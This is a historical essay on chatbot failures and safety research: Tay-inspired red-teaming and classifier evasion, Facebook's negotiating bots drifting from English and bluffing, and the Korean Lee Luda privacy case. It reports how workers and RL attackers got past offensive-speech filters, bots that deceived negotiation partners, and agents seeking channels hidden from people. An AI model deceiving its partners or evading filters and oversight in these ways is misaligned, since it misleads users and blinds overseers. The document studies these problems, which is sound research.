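The first step was to build a better detector of offensive language. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) cited the attacks on Tay as an example of what such a detector would have to withstand. The researchers, most of them at Facebook, began by training a classifier, a program that sorts messages into offensive and safe, on comments by Wikipedia editors. They then paid online workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier labeled safe. After collecting 1,000 of these, they retrained the classifier and had the workers try again, for three rounds in all.

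The workers soon found that swearing did not get past the classifier. Profanity appeared in 18.2 percent of their messages when they could write anything offensive, but in under 3 percent in every round when they had to fool the classifier. To fool it, they relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

The researchers scored each classifier from 0 to 100, and a classifier could score high only if it caught most offensive messages and rarely flagged safe ones. On messages that workers had written to fool it, a classifier trained on freely written abuse scored 41.8, while one trained on the trick messages scored 67.6. That training also lowered the score on ordinary Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0.

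This classifier had learned only from messages that people wrote. Another Facebook team applied the same idea to chatbot replies in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). The team asked workers to goad several bots into unsafe replies and mark each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people checked the labels. The team collected 5,784 conversations with about 79,000 messages. Around 40 percent were offensive, and the bots had written a third of those.

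Xu and colleagues compared two main ways of making Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot safer. One was a filter, a separate classifier that checked the user's message and the bot's planned reply. If it flagged either, the bot changed the subject. The other, which they called "baked-in" safety, changed the training data. Wherever a classifier flagged a conversation, the researchers replaced the original reply with a change of subject, so the model would learn to deflect without a filter. This mattered because Facebook released its models openly, and anyone who downloads a model can remove a separate filter.

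Human judges then rated each version's replies in 180 provocative conversations that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

| Version of BlenderBot | Replies judged acceptable |
|---|---|
| No safety measures | 55.0% |
| Filter from the 2019 project | 78.2% |
| Baked-in safety (better of the versions tested) | 78.3% |
| New filter, without the provoked conversations | 87.2% |
| New filter, trained on the provoked conversations | 94.4% |
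| The same filter plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

People found the filtered versions in this table about as engaging as the original. The 94.4 percent probably overstates how well the best filter works, because its training data and the test came from the same exercise. A determined user with a new trick might get past the filter more often than the paid workers did.

The paper also tested two of the simpler remedies from 2016. One was Azeem Azhar's suggestion that Microsoft give Tay a list of banned terms. When Xu and colleagues stopped BlenderBot from using listed words, a classifier still flagged 9.1 or 7.9 percent of its replies to Reddit conversations, depending on the list, down from 10.0 percent. The bot could still form offensive replies from harmless words.

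Avoiding whole subjects, as Zo did, worked better but made the bot less appealing to talk to. A filter for politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0 to 73.3 percent, but judges preferred talking to the original version by 63 to 37. In ordinary conversation, the bot changed the subject in 8 percent of its replies with the topic filter, against 0.3 percent with the filter trained on provocation. These figures support the complaint about Zo, although they do not show whose conversations the filter cut short, which was Schlesinger and colleagues' concern.

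### The "Instigator (Tay) effect"

A year later Tay gave its name to a category of test. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, wanted quick checks that researchers could run before they released a chatbot. They divided the dangers into three:

- **Instigator (Tay) effect:** the system itself produces harmful content.
- **Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect:** the system agrees with a user's harmful remark or otherwise answers it badly. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements back on them. One of the paper's examples is Zo, which joined in when a user made a sexist generalization.
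- **Impostor effect:** the system gives unsafe advice when someone's health or life is at stake.

The test for the Tay effect used four sets of 180 inputs. One set contained friendly small talk, one ordinary Twitter messages, and one plainly offensive remarks. The fourth came from conversations in which workers had tried to provoke Facebook's bots. The paper justified the fourth set by citing Tay and the argument by Miller and colleagues that designers must expect such attacks. Three automatic tools checked each reply: a list of offensive words, Facebook's classifier, and Perspective, a Google service that scores how toxic a text is.

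At least one tool flagged 1 to 13 percent of replies to small talk, depending on which of the study's five chatbots was replying. The range was 19 to 44 percent for replies to plainly offensive remarks and 9 to 36 percent for replies to deliberate provocation. The figures for provocation may be lower only because, as Dinan and colleagues suggested, either the chatbots or the tools missed the workers' subtler insults.

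The tools were unreliable. On 500 messages that people had labeled, the word list caught 7 percent of the unsafe ones, Perspective 35 percent and the classifier 49 percent. The classifier also flagged harmless messages, such as a bot's remark that it preferred whiskey to wine. The paper warns that developers could game the tests, and that passing them does not prove a chatbot is safe.

The name only partly fits Tay, because Tay's copying of users' words looks more like the fault named after ELIZA. Kuki, the only chatbot in the study that relied mainly on hand-written rules, had a similar weakness, and its most offensive replies often echoed what the user had just written.

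### Letting one model provoke another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) opens with the sentence from Lee's apology that admits a "critical oversight", and uses the phrase several more times for what the researchers hoped to prevent. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave before release so that its developers can fix the faults. The researchers, most of whom worked at DeepMind, used a language model to do this because human testers are expensive and overlook things.

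In their method, one model wrote questions, a chatbot based on DeepMind's large model Gopher answered them, and a classifier decided whether each answer was offensive. The classifier was trained on conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected, so the automated method still depended on rude messages that people had sent to Facebook's bots two years earlier.

In the simplest version, the researchers had the first model continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, and 3.7 percent of them, more than 18,000, drew an offensive answer. The researchers then trained this model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the chatbot gave an offensive answer. The most aggressive version drew offensive answers over 40 percent of the time, but 78 percent of its questions contained the same word because it repeatedly exploited one weakness. A milder version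 produced questions that were roughly as effective and varied as those of the paid workers.

The automated questions also exposed faults that the workers had missed. Of the 100 phrases most likely to appear in an offensive answer, 37 never occurred in the conversations from Facebook. Developers could remove the causes of some faults. For example, the chatbot told an offensive joke about dyslexia that appeared 546 times in its training data.

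After testing for offensive language, Perez and colleagues replaced the classifier with a program that looked for answers containing text copied from the training data, and found 1,709. In another experiment, they asked for contact details, and 3,206 of 100,000 answers contained a phone number, including some real ones. They acknowledge that outsiders could use the same technique to attack commercial chatbots, and that an attacker has to succeed only once.

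### From offensive speech to alignment

Testers can use much the same procedure to look for problems other than insults by changing the difficult questions they ask and how they judge the answers. Offensive speech was a convenient place to start because untrained workers could both provoke and recognize it.

Anthropic, an AI company whose founders were mainly concerned with the safety of advanced systems, showed how attacks on chatbots could contribute to alignment research. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 workers to get harmful replies from the company's models. At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model that scored replies for harmlessness. They then used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning from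 human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people prefer. This method was already one of the main practical tools of alignment research, and the attacks provided examples of what the models should avoid.

Models with this training became harder to provoke as they grew larger, according to the harmlessness scores, while the other types did not. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had trained those models to get high scores, and the workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. Three reviewers also rated the success of a sample of 1,000 attacks, and their agreement with one another and with the original worker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models that were hardest to provoke generated 16 replies and offered only the least harmful ones. They tended to stay harmless by being evasive, which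 had also been the complaint about Zo.

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, by then at Anthropic, extended a technique for exposing rude chatbots to the study of long-term risks. They had language models write tests for other kinds of behavior. Some tests measured whether a model flattered its users. Others measured whether it would say that it wanted more resources or wished to avoid being shut down. Nick Bostrom had described these dangers in *Superintelligence*, and AI safety researchers feared them from much more capable systems.

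By 2025 and 2026 the leading developers were using most of these methods together. They trained models to refuse harmful requests, placed classifiers around the riskiest uses, hired outside specialists to attack new models, and ran large-scale automated tests. Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has the same three parts as the DeepMind experiment: one model plays the user, a second is the target, and a third judges the conversation for faults such as deception. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial tests. Offensive speech is now a small part of this work. Testers focus more on whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks and on what models do when they operate a computer on their own.

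The two fields still disagree, although they now share a method and can use the same data and tools to argue about it. An ethics researcher can object that a harmlessness score averages the opinions of paid workers and gives no extra weight to the people a chatbot insults. In Anthropic's survey of its workers, about 82 percent of those who answered were white. A safety researcher can object that a model may learn to give the right answers during testing and behave differently later.

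### Was Tay the reason or the example?

All the papers in this line except Anthropic's give Tay some role. They differ in how much depends on it.

| Work | What Tay supplied | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | The subject of the paper | Warnings that the same authors had published in 2008 and 2011 |
| Henderson and colleagues | An example, used twice | Research on biased data and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
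| Dinan and colleagues (2019) | One of two opening examples | A "build it, break it" method first used for secure software |
| Xu and colleagues | A few sentences in the review of earlier work | The 2019 method and the known faults of models trained on Reddit |
| Dinan and colleagues (2021) | The name of a category and the reason for one of its four test settings | The conversations used in that setting |
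| Perez and colleagues | The opening quotation and the idea of a "critical oversight" | The data for the classifier, and research on leaks of private information |

The 2021 test is the one most plausibly traced to Tay. The link runs from the chatbot to the argument that designers must expect attacks, and from that argument to a setting that simulates one. But Facebook had collected the conversations a year earlier, for a paper that mentions Tay only in passing. Facebook had a more immediate reason for that project. It was training chatbots on Reddit comments, and almost half of BlenderBot's replies to provocation were unacceptable.

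Researchers were also working on offensive language for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Social media companies needed to find abusive posts, and 528 teams signed up for a single contest on the problem in 2020, according to Xu and colleagues. Simply counting papers on chatbot testing before and after 2016, the year of Tay, could also overstate Tay's influence. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which is mainly about the quality of conversation, traces the current interest in automatic scoring of chatbots to that year, but attributes it to a paper that found the usual automatic scores were misleading.

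Researchers could also use Tay to support different arguments because nobody outside Microsoft knew exactly what had gone wrong. Henderson and colleagues could present it as a product of biased data, Miller and colleagues as software that learned from the wrong people, and Perez and colleagues as the target of an attack that better testing would have anticipated. Each explanation suited the remedy the paper proposed. Tay probably made it easier to persuade other researchers that testers should behave like hostile users, but most of the methods, and the need for them, would have existed without it. By 2022 researchers no longer needed the example. Ganguli and colleagues introduced their 38,961 attacks with a long list of known harms from language models that did not include Tay.

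## Facebook's negotiating bots, 2017: a false shutdown story

Sixteen months after Tay, news outlets in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in alarm because they had invented their own language. The bots had done no harm and no one at Facebook had panicked, so the story is a good test of whether news coverage alone can change what researchers, regulators and funders do.

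### The bargaining game

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, tried to build chatbots that could negotiate with people in ordinary English. The researchers, from Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology, used a simple game in which two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide them. Each player has a private list of what the objects are worth. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each player, but the individual values differ, and the researchers chose them so that the players could never both score 10. The players exchange messages, and then each enters the deal they think they have made. If the entries conflict, or the players give up without a deal, both score zero.

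In one game from the paper, a bot and a paid online worker had these values:

| Object | Number | Value of each to the bot | Value of each to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The bot began by offering the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, but accepted when the bot asked for just the hats. The bot scored 10 points (two hats at 5 each), and the person scored 6 (four books at 1 each, plus 2 for the ball). If they had taken one hat each and the person had kept the rest, the bot would have scored 5 and the person 8. The bot's opening demand had included the four books, which were worthless to it, so giving them up looked like a concession.

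The bots first learned by imitating 5,808 negotiations between pairs of people. This gave them fluent English, but they compromised too readily. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a bot negotiated with another bot and, after each game, became more likely to send the messages that had led to a high score. They also had some bots plan ahead by drafting ten possible messages before each turn, simulating five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sending the message with the best average result.

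### Why the wording drifted from English

The reward depended only on who got which objects. In the game above, the bot earned 5 points for each hat it got if both players entered the same deal, whether it had asked in a clear sentence or a string of repeated pronouns.

A strange message usually fails with a partner that understands only English, but it can succeed when both bots keep learning. If one bot happens to repeat a word and the other responds in a way that leads to a good deal, training strengthens both behaviors. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes this as two learners adapting to each other until they share conventions that people do not. Dhruv Batra, one of the Facebook researchers, gave the example of a bot that says "the" five times to ask for five copies of something.

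In the exchange that became famous, a bot called Bob wrote "i can i i everything else", and a bot called Alice answered "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" several more times. How much this meant is unclear. Kahn translates a similar line of Bob's as a request for three objects (*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, 2026). A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that such conversations sometimes still ended in successful deals. The linguist Mark Liberman suspected "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident". He thought the bots' system was probably not like a human language, though he had too little information to be sure (*balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, Language Log, 2017).

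Lewis and colleagues corrected the drift by letting only one bot learn from the rewards and keeping its partner fixed as an imitator of people, so the learner had to use something close to English to be understood. They also gave the learner a round of imitation training after every four rounds of reward training. This worked well but not perfectly. The learner's score on a measure of how poorly a model predicts what people write still rose from 5.47 to 5.86, although they note that the bot may have been making different bargaining choices. They mention the drift only in passing, as a problem they had already dealt with.

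### How the story changed between June and August

Facebook's June 14 announcement was mostly about negotiation, but it also said that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". On the same day, the news agency AFP published *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), a neutral report that covered how the bots pretended to be interested in things they did not want.

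Other writers soon picked out the remark about language. The Atlantic found it in "a buried line" of the researchers' report and called it a glimpse of the future of language. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) reprinted the passage. The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) called the result "mostly gibberish". An article on the World Economic Forum's website, *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language*, said this was not a sign of an imminent "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines rapidly surpass human intelligence. No panic followed when The Atlantic printed Bob and Alice's conversation on June 20.

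On July 14, Fast Company's design site asked in the headline of a longer article whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. The introduction, as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, said that Facebook's researchers had noticed the new language and added, "Then they stopped it." The article was calm and correctly explained why they had stopped it. The next day, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". On July 24, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called such doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Journalists now had both an eerie transcript from Facebook's laboratory and a public quarrel about dangerous AI involving the company's chief executive.

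The Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced how the story then spread. The website Inquisitr published a version on July 29 that linked the transcript to Skynet from the *Terminator* films. Tech Times cited Inquisitr on July 30, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets that ran the story took it from IANS. The agency also reported that the incident had happened days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, but Facebook had published the experiment almost six weeks before the quarrel.

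BGR's *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI* made the most extreme claims, saying that Facebook "had no choice but to shut down the system" and that "the events of this weekend" might make Zuckerberg more worried about AI. No such events had taken place. BGR seems to have taken its transcript from Fast Company, since both quote Bob as writing "I can can I I everything else", whereas The Atlantic's version has only one "can". In Britain, The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel declared an "artificial intelligence emergency".

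### The corrections

Researchers and journalists soon corrected the story. On July 31, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post. The same day, McKay (2017), in *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*, compared the spread of the story to a game of telephone. The next day, The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* quoted the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who said the bots were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told the fact-checking site Snopes: "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He added that, by the newspapers' standard, researchers shut down AI every time they stop a job on a computer.

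The headlines were partly true. Lewis also told Snopes that when the bots stopped using English words as people do, "we stopped those experiments" and tried other techniques. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Fast Company article, told BOOM that the researchers had probably shut the bots down briefly to reprogram them. But the researchers stopped only a few trial runs, because the bots were no use for talking to people, and then continued the project. In December, two of them published a follow-up, *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), which separated the choice of what to say from the choice of words and applied the reward only to the former, so the bots could learn to bargain better while still writing ordinary English.

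Some corrections were themselves incomplete or wrong. The Register wrote that Facebook had fixed "a software bug", but the software had worked as designed, and the problem was what the researchers had chosen to reward. The Independent amended its article, *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017), to explain that nobody had been afraid, but kept the headline.

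Lipton partly blamed large companies' research labs, which he thought promoted their results too aggressively. Facebook's announcement gives him some support, since it referred to the agents' "own language" before any newspaper did. *If software is narrative* (2018), a study of the stories people tell about software, blames an unclear press release as well as technical misunderstanding and media sensationalism.

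### Why a harmless result fit a story about escaping machines

BGR's article contains nearly every element of a frame as Entman defines it. BGR presented the problem as machines that people could neither understand nor control, and the cause as the bots themselves, "deciding for themselves what was best". It judged Zuckerberg too relaxed about the danger and presented shutting down the bots as the remedy. It left out that the researchers had never rewarded the bots for using English, a fact that would have made the result look like an ordinary oversight.

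The lack of harm did not count against the story, because readers who believed that engineers had stopped the bots just in time would not expect any. Microsoft had hurriedly withdrawn Tay the year before, which made a panicked shutdown easier to believe. Unlike Tay's insults, the conversation between Bob and Alice also looked as if it might have a hidden meaning. *If software is narrative* argues that software attracts such stories because most people, and sometimes even its programmers, cannot see how it works.

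This framing clearly suggested long-term risks. Reporters had mostly blamed Tay's behavior on its users, but they presented Facebook's bots themselves as the danger, in the same month that Musk was warning about human extinction.

### What the alarm got right

The bots had pursued the reward in a way their designers did not intend, because the reward left out something the designers wanted. AI safety researchers study this problem, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had discussed several forms of it a year earlier. The result here was easy to notice and correct. Safety researchers worry about systems where the omission is harder to see or causes damage before anyone sees it. Lewis tried to reassure Snopes by saying that AI systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". A safety researcher could agree and still be worried, since people often leave things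 out of the goals they give.

The paper contains another example, unrelated to language. The bots that used both reward training and planning learned to keep repeating the same demand. This worked against the simulated partner, but real people often walked away. These bots reached a deal in 57.2 percent of negotiations with people, compared with 76.5 percent for the bots that only imitated. With failed negotiations counted as zero, they averaged 4.6 points against people, while the imitators averaged 4.7. Against the simulated partner, the same training and planning had raised the average from 5.4 to 8.3.

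Researchers on deception have paid more attention to the worthless books than to the strange language. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to, and *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of such cases, cites the experiment for that reason. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses the same game to study how newer models mislead each other. "Deceive" may be too strong for the 2017 bots, because they could have scored well in the simulated conversations by asking for a lot and then giving some of it up, without any idea what the other player believed.

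The worry about private languages is also reasonable in principle, because people can't easily supervise systems whose messages they can't read. Even as he debunked the panic, McKay allowed that there were "probably good reasons" to prevent machines from developing such a language. Kahn thinks future agents may well develop one if they learn mainly from rewards and have to cooperate.

### Research on language drift, but little sign of wider influence

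The experiment led to further research on what specialists now call language drift. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) cited the experiment as evidence of the problem and measured the drift more exactly. They had one program translate French captions into English and another translate that English into German. The programs then trained together, with a reward that depended only on the German. The researchers scored both the German and the intermediate English against human translations, with higher scores being better.

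| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| Reward for good German only | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| Added reward for plausible English | 26.88 | 21.63 |
| Added rewards for plausible English and for matching a picture | 27.87 | 23.65 |

Rewarding only the German improved it but made the English much worse. A reward for plausible English recovered much of the loss but could not guarantee the right meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a program that is meant to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" but sends a fluent sentence about democracy. Checking the English against a photograph of the scene helped prevent such errors. The German was also better with these constraints than without them, so the drift was not the best way to do the task.

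Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried a different remedy. They copied a program, trained the copy briefly on the task, had the original imitate the copy's messages, and repeated the cycle. This reduced drift and improved performance on the task.

Researchers did take up the problem, but probably because of the experiment rather than the headlines. Lee and colleagues wanted programs that people could talk to and understand, which had been Facebook's aim too. Research on the subject also began before the panic. In March 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel at OpenAI published a paper on agents that invent a language, and Lee and colleagues cite related work from the 1990s.

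The case that the story affected policy or funding is weak. The drifting bots were not a product, so regulators had no customer complaints to investigate. A funder who read past the headlines would have learned that the researchers had solved the problem before they announced it. Musk's call for regulation came two weeks before the shutdown story, so it could not have been a response to it. His speech and the quarrel with Zuckerberg also make it hard to attribute any change in public opinion that summer to the bots.

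The story's clearest legacy is in later news coverage. In early 2026, some AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, appeared to ask for private channels where people could not read their messages. Alarmed headlines followed, and Batra told Kahn that it felt like "that same movie" again. The explanation was probably different this time, because Moltbook's agents were language models that had finished training, so no reward was pushing them away from English as they posted. Kahn thinks they were mostly imitating science fiction and the way people write online, and some posts may have come from human prompts or marketing. Batra pointed out that the agents' training data must also have included news coverage of his experiment.

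## Lee Luda, 2021: a Korean chatbot and a fine for misused private messages

The South Korean startup Scatter Lab released the chatbot Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020. Luda played a 20-year-old female college student who would be "everyone's first-ever AI friend". Within three weeks, it had insulted minorities and given out strangers' personal details, and the company had taken it offline. Unlike the false story about Facebook's bots, Luda gave regulators plenty to act on, and Scatter Lab was later fined and sued.

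### A character made of private messages

Scatter Lab already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that looked for signs of affection in text messages. Users uploaded conversations they had with a partner on KakaoTalk, the messaging app that over 90 percent of South Koreans use. According to *South Korea*, an account by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the company trained Luda on about 9.4 billion of these messages from some 600,000 users. Luda replied by picking one of about 100 million stored messages by women in their twenties.

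Luda's answers were therefore sentences that real young women had typed in private, which is probably why it sounded so natural. The same design explains both of its failures, since people say cruel things in private and also tell each other where they live. When asked about disabled people, Luda said "They have no choice but to die", and it said that Black people "look creepy", according to Asia Economy's *"Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy*. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh, 2025) describes other chats in which Luda disclosed real names, bank accounts and addresses down to the apartment number. Oh adds that only the person who uploaded a conversation could have agreed to anything. The other person had no way of knowing that Scatter Lab had the messages.

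The cause is much clearer than in Tay's case because a government agency investigated and published what it found.

### Three scandals in two weeks

Luda attracted little press attention at first. *AI 챗봇 ‘이루다’ 논란의 이슈 변화와 시사점* (Choi and Hong, 2021), a study of how the controversy changed, found only six news articles from before January 8, 2021, although Scatter Lab had begun a trial with 1,500 testers in June 2020.

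The trouble had started on December 30, when someone posted on Arca.live, an online forum used mostly by men, about sexualizing Luda. Others wrote guides to turning the character into a "sex slave" and posted screenshots of their conversations as proof. On January 8 Scatter Lab replied that it had expected sexual harassment and taken precautions, but had not managed to prevent every inappropriate conversation.

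Luda was a program, so it is not obvious whom this abuse harmed. Oh criticizes the company's decision to present its product as a slender, flawless young woman, arguing that such design choices reinforce stereotypes of women as helpful and submissive. Another Korean study, *인공지능 기술 신화로서 의인화 비판*, objects to presenting Luda as a person at all, partly because this helps technology appear neutral.

Over the next few days, users publicized Luda's slurs, and reporters learned where its sentences came from. Lee Jae-woong, founder of the internet company Daum, called it "a big problem" for a chatbot with so many users to spread discrimination. Scatter Lab announced on January 11 that it would suspend the service, and did so the next day, 20 days after the launch. Oh notes that the company backed down only after it also faced privacy allegations. That suggests privacy was decisive, but the complaints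 came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

On January 15 the company said it would destroy Luda's database and conversation model as soon as investigators had finished with them, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. It said it would delete the original conversations from its apps only for users who asked.

### How the news coverage shifted

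Choi and Hong collected 963 articles from Naver, South Korea's main news portal, and analyzed the 849 left after removing duplicates and very short items. They used topic modeling, in which a program groups articles by words that tend to occur together and the researchers then name each group. This produced 16 topics over three periods. The table combines those topics under the broader issues that Choi and Hong identified, but shows abuse by users separately from the other ethical questions.

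| Main topic of the article | January 8–12 | January 13–15 | January 16–February 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse of Luda by users | 18% | – | – |
| Hate speech, bias and AI ethics | 24% | 40% | 35% |
| Privacy | 33% | 55% | 59% |
| Suspension of the service | 25% | – | – |
| Quarrel over sexual fan fiction | – | 5% | 6% |
| Number of articles | 340 | 256 | 247 |

Users' abuse of Luda was the first scandal, but the press covered it as a separate topic for only five days. The abuse then led to an online argument between men and women. After critics condemned the men who had harassed Luda, other people petitioned the government to punish the writers of sexual stories about male pop stars, some of whom were minors. Meanwhile, privacy grew from a third of the coverage to well over half. By late January the largest single topic was a group lawsuit against Scatter Lab, with 66 articles. Another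 42 covered new privacy rules for AI developers, and 38 dealt mainly with complaints from civic groups.

These percentages are rougher than they look, because the method assigns each article only one topic. Many of the articles about the decision to destroy the model must also have mentioned the slurs. The method also doesn't record whom the articles blamed. Still, this coverage differed greatly from the coverage of Tay, which focused on Tay's users and ignored legal questions.

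Korean coverage treated Luda almost entirely as a case of near-term harm. None of the 16 topics concerned machines that might escape human control. Even Daum's *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, which compared Luda with Tay, complained that what people call artificial intelligence was "sounding just plain dumb".

### What the regulator punished

The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's data protection authority, opened an investigation on January 12, 2021, the day the service stopped. Asia Economy reported that officials visited Scatter Lab's office and that the company maintained there was "no legal issue" with how it had obtained consent. On April 28, the commission announced that it had found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* describes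 each one.

The commission's most important finding concerned consent. Both apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" as a possible use of people's data, and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The commission ruled that users could not have guessed from those words that a chatbot would repeat their messages to strangers. The company had therefore used the data beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

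Scatter Lab also violated the act by publishing KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. From October 2019 to January 2021, it shared 1,431 messages there along with AI models. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, as well as people's gender and their relationship to the person they were writing to. Korean law lets companies share pseudonymized data, in which they have removed or replaced identifying details, but Article 28-2(2) of the act forbids them to include anything that could identify a particular person.

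Most of the remaining violations concerned the company's general handling of data:

- It collected information about roughly 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, including 39,000 through Luda itself.
- It processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent.
- It kept the data of people who had closed their accounts.
- It failed to delete or set apart the data of people who had not used the apps for over a year.

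None of the eight violations concerned hate speech or the sexual abuse of the character. If Scatter Lab had paid writers to invent Luda's sentences, and the chatbot had made the same remarks about disabled people, the commission would have had no grounds to punish the company under this law.

Accounts of the case disagree about the size of the fine and the number of people who used Luda. Oh puts the fine at 133 million won, but Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) gives the two parts of the penalty as 55.5 million and 47.8 million won, which total 103.3 million (about $92,900 at the time). The higher figure is probably a mistake. Koreans count large sums in units of a hundred million and ten thousand, so the total is written as 1 of the first unit and 330 of the second, which is easy to misread as 133 million. Yonhap reported more than 750,000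 users in three weeks, while Choi and Hong give about 800,000. The commission's figure of 600,000 is the number of app users whose messages Scatter Lab used to train Luda, not the number of people who chatted with it.

The fine was small, about 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company had used. But it was the first time South Korea had penalized an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data, and the commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said he hoped the decision would guide others. Yoon also said "even the experts did not agree" about the case.

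The disagreement was partly about whether companies could comply. In *인공지능채팅 서비스의 개인정보보호법 위반으로 인한 제재처분 사례 분석*, a lawyer's analysis in a Korean law journal, Park (2021) accepted that vague consent would probably not hold up. But he pointed out that finding and removing every personal detail in billions of informal messages is very difficult in practice, and that companies could not easily tell how much removal would be enough. He wanted legislators to define and permit fair uses of data. Civic groups had drawn the opposite conclusion in January, when they asked the commission to punish Scatter Lab severely. They argued that AI companies' ethics "should not rely on goodwill" and that the country needed clear legal rules, Asia Economy reported.

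### The users' lawsuit

Some of the app's users also went to court. Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reports that 286 people had signed up for a group lawsuit by January 21, 2021, and later headlines put the number at about 400.

The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on June 12, 2025. *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the court found that the company had never obtained clear and meaningful consent. The court rejected Scatter Lab's defenses that it had pseudonymized the messages well enough and that training a chatbot counted as "scientific research", which does not require consent. If the court had accepted the research defense, other Korean developers might have been able to train commercial systems on private messages without asking.

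The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won (roughly $73 to $290). *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal. Only people who joined the suit can collect, which limits the cost. If all 600,000 users received the lowest award, the company would owe 60 billion won, more than nine times the 6.4 billion that Oh says it had raised from investors.

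### Why Luda had legal consequences and Tay had none

Luda's slurs resembled Tay's, and both companies apologized and withdrew their chatbots. The cases differed legally because of their data. Microsoft had described Tay's data as public, so the people Tay targeted could complain of insults but not of misused data. Luda's sentences came from the private messages of people who could recognize their own words, show that they had used the apps and explain what they had lost.

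The Korean complainants could also rely on a privacy law whose rules on consent, children's data and deletion applied to any company that handled personal information. Nobody had to settle who is responsible for what a learning machine says, which had been a large part of the debate about Tay. The United States had no general federal privacy law in 2016, although such a law might not have covered Tay's tweets.

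South Korea also had an agency that could enter the company's office, establish the facts and impose a penalty without waiting for a court. The agency took about 100 days, while the lawsuit took more than four years to reach a first judgment. Organized groups also used the event, as research on focusing events suggests they would. Civic organizations filed their complaint on January 13, a day after the service stopped.

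The law also influenced which part of the failure had lasting consequences. Users' sexual abuse of Luda started the scandal, and Luda's hate speech made it national, but only the misuse of data broke a law that a regulator could readily enforce. In response, some legal scholars called for a general anti-discrimination law that would cover AI.

### Korean AI ethics before and after Luda

Choi and Hong call Luda the first case to make the Korean public aware of AI ethics, and Oh says it "inaugurated nationwide discourses" on the subject. This is plausible for the public, though neither study includes opinion polls. It is less true of the government and large companies. The messaging company Kakao had published an ethics charter for its algorithms in 2018, and the government adopted national ethical standards for AI on December 23, 2020, the day Luda launched, after about a year of work.

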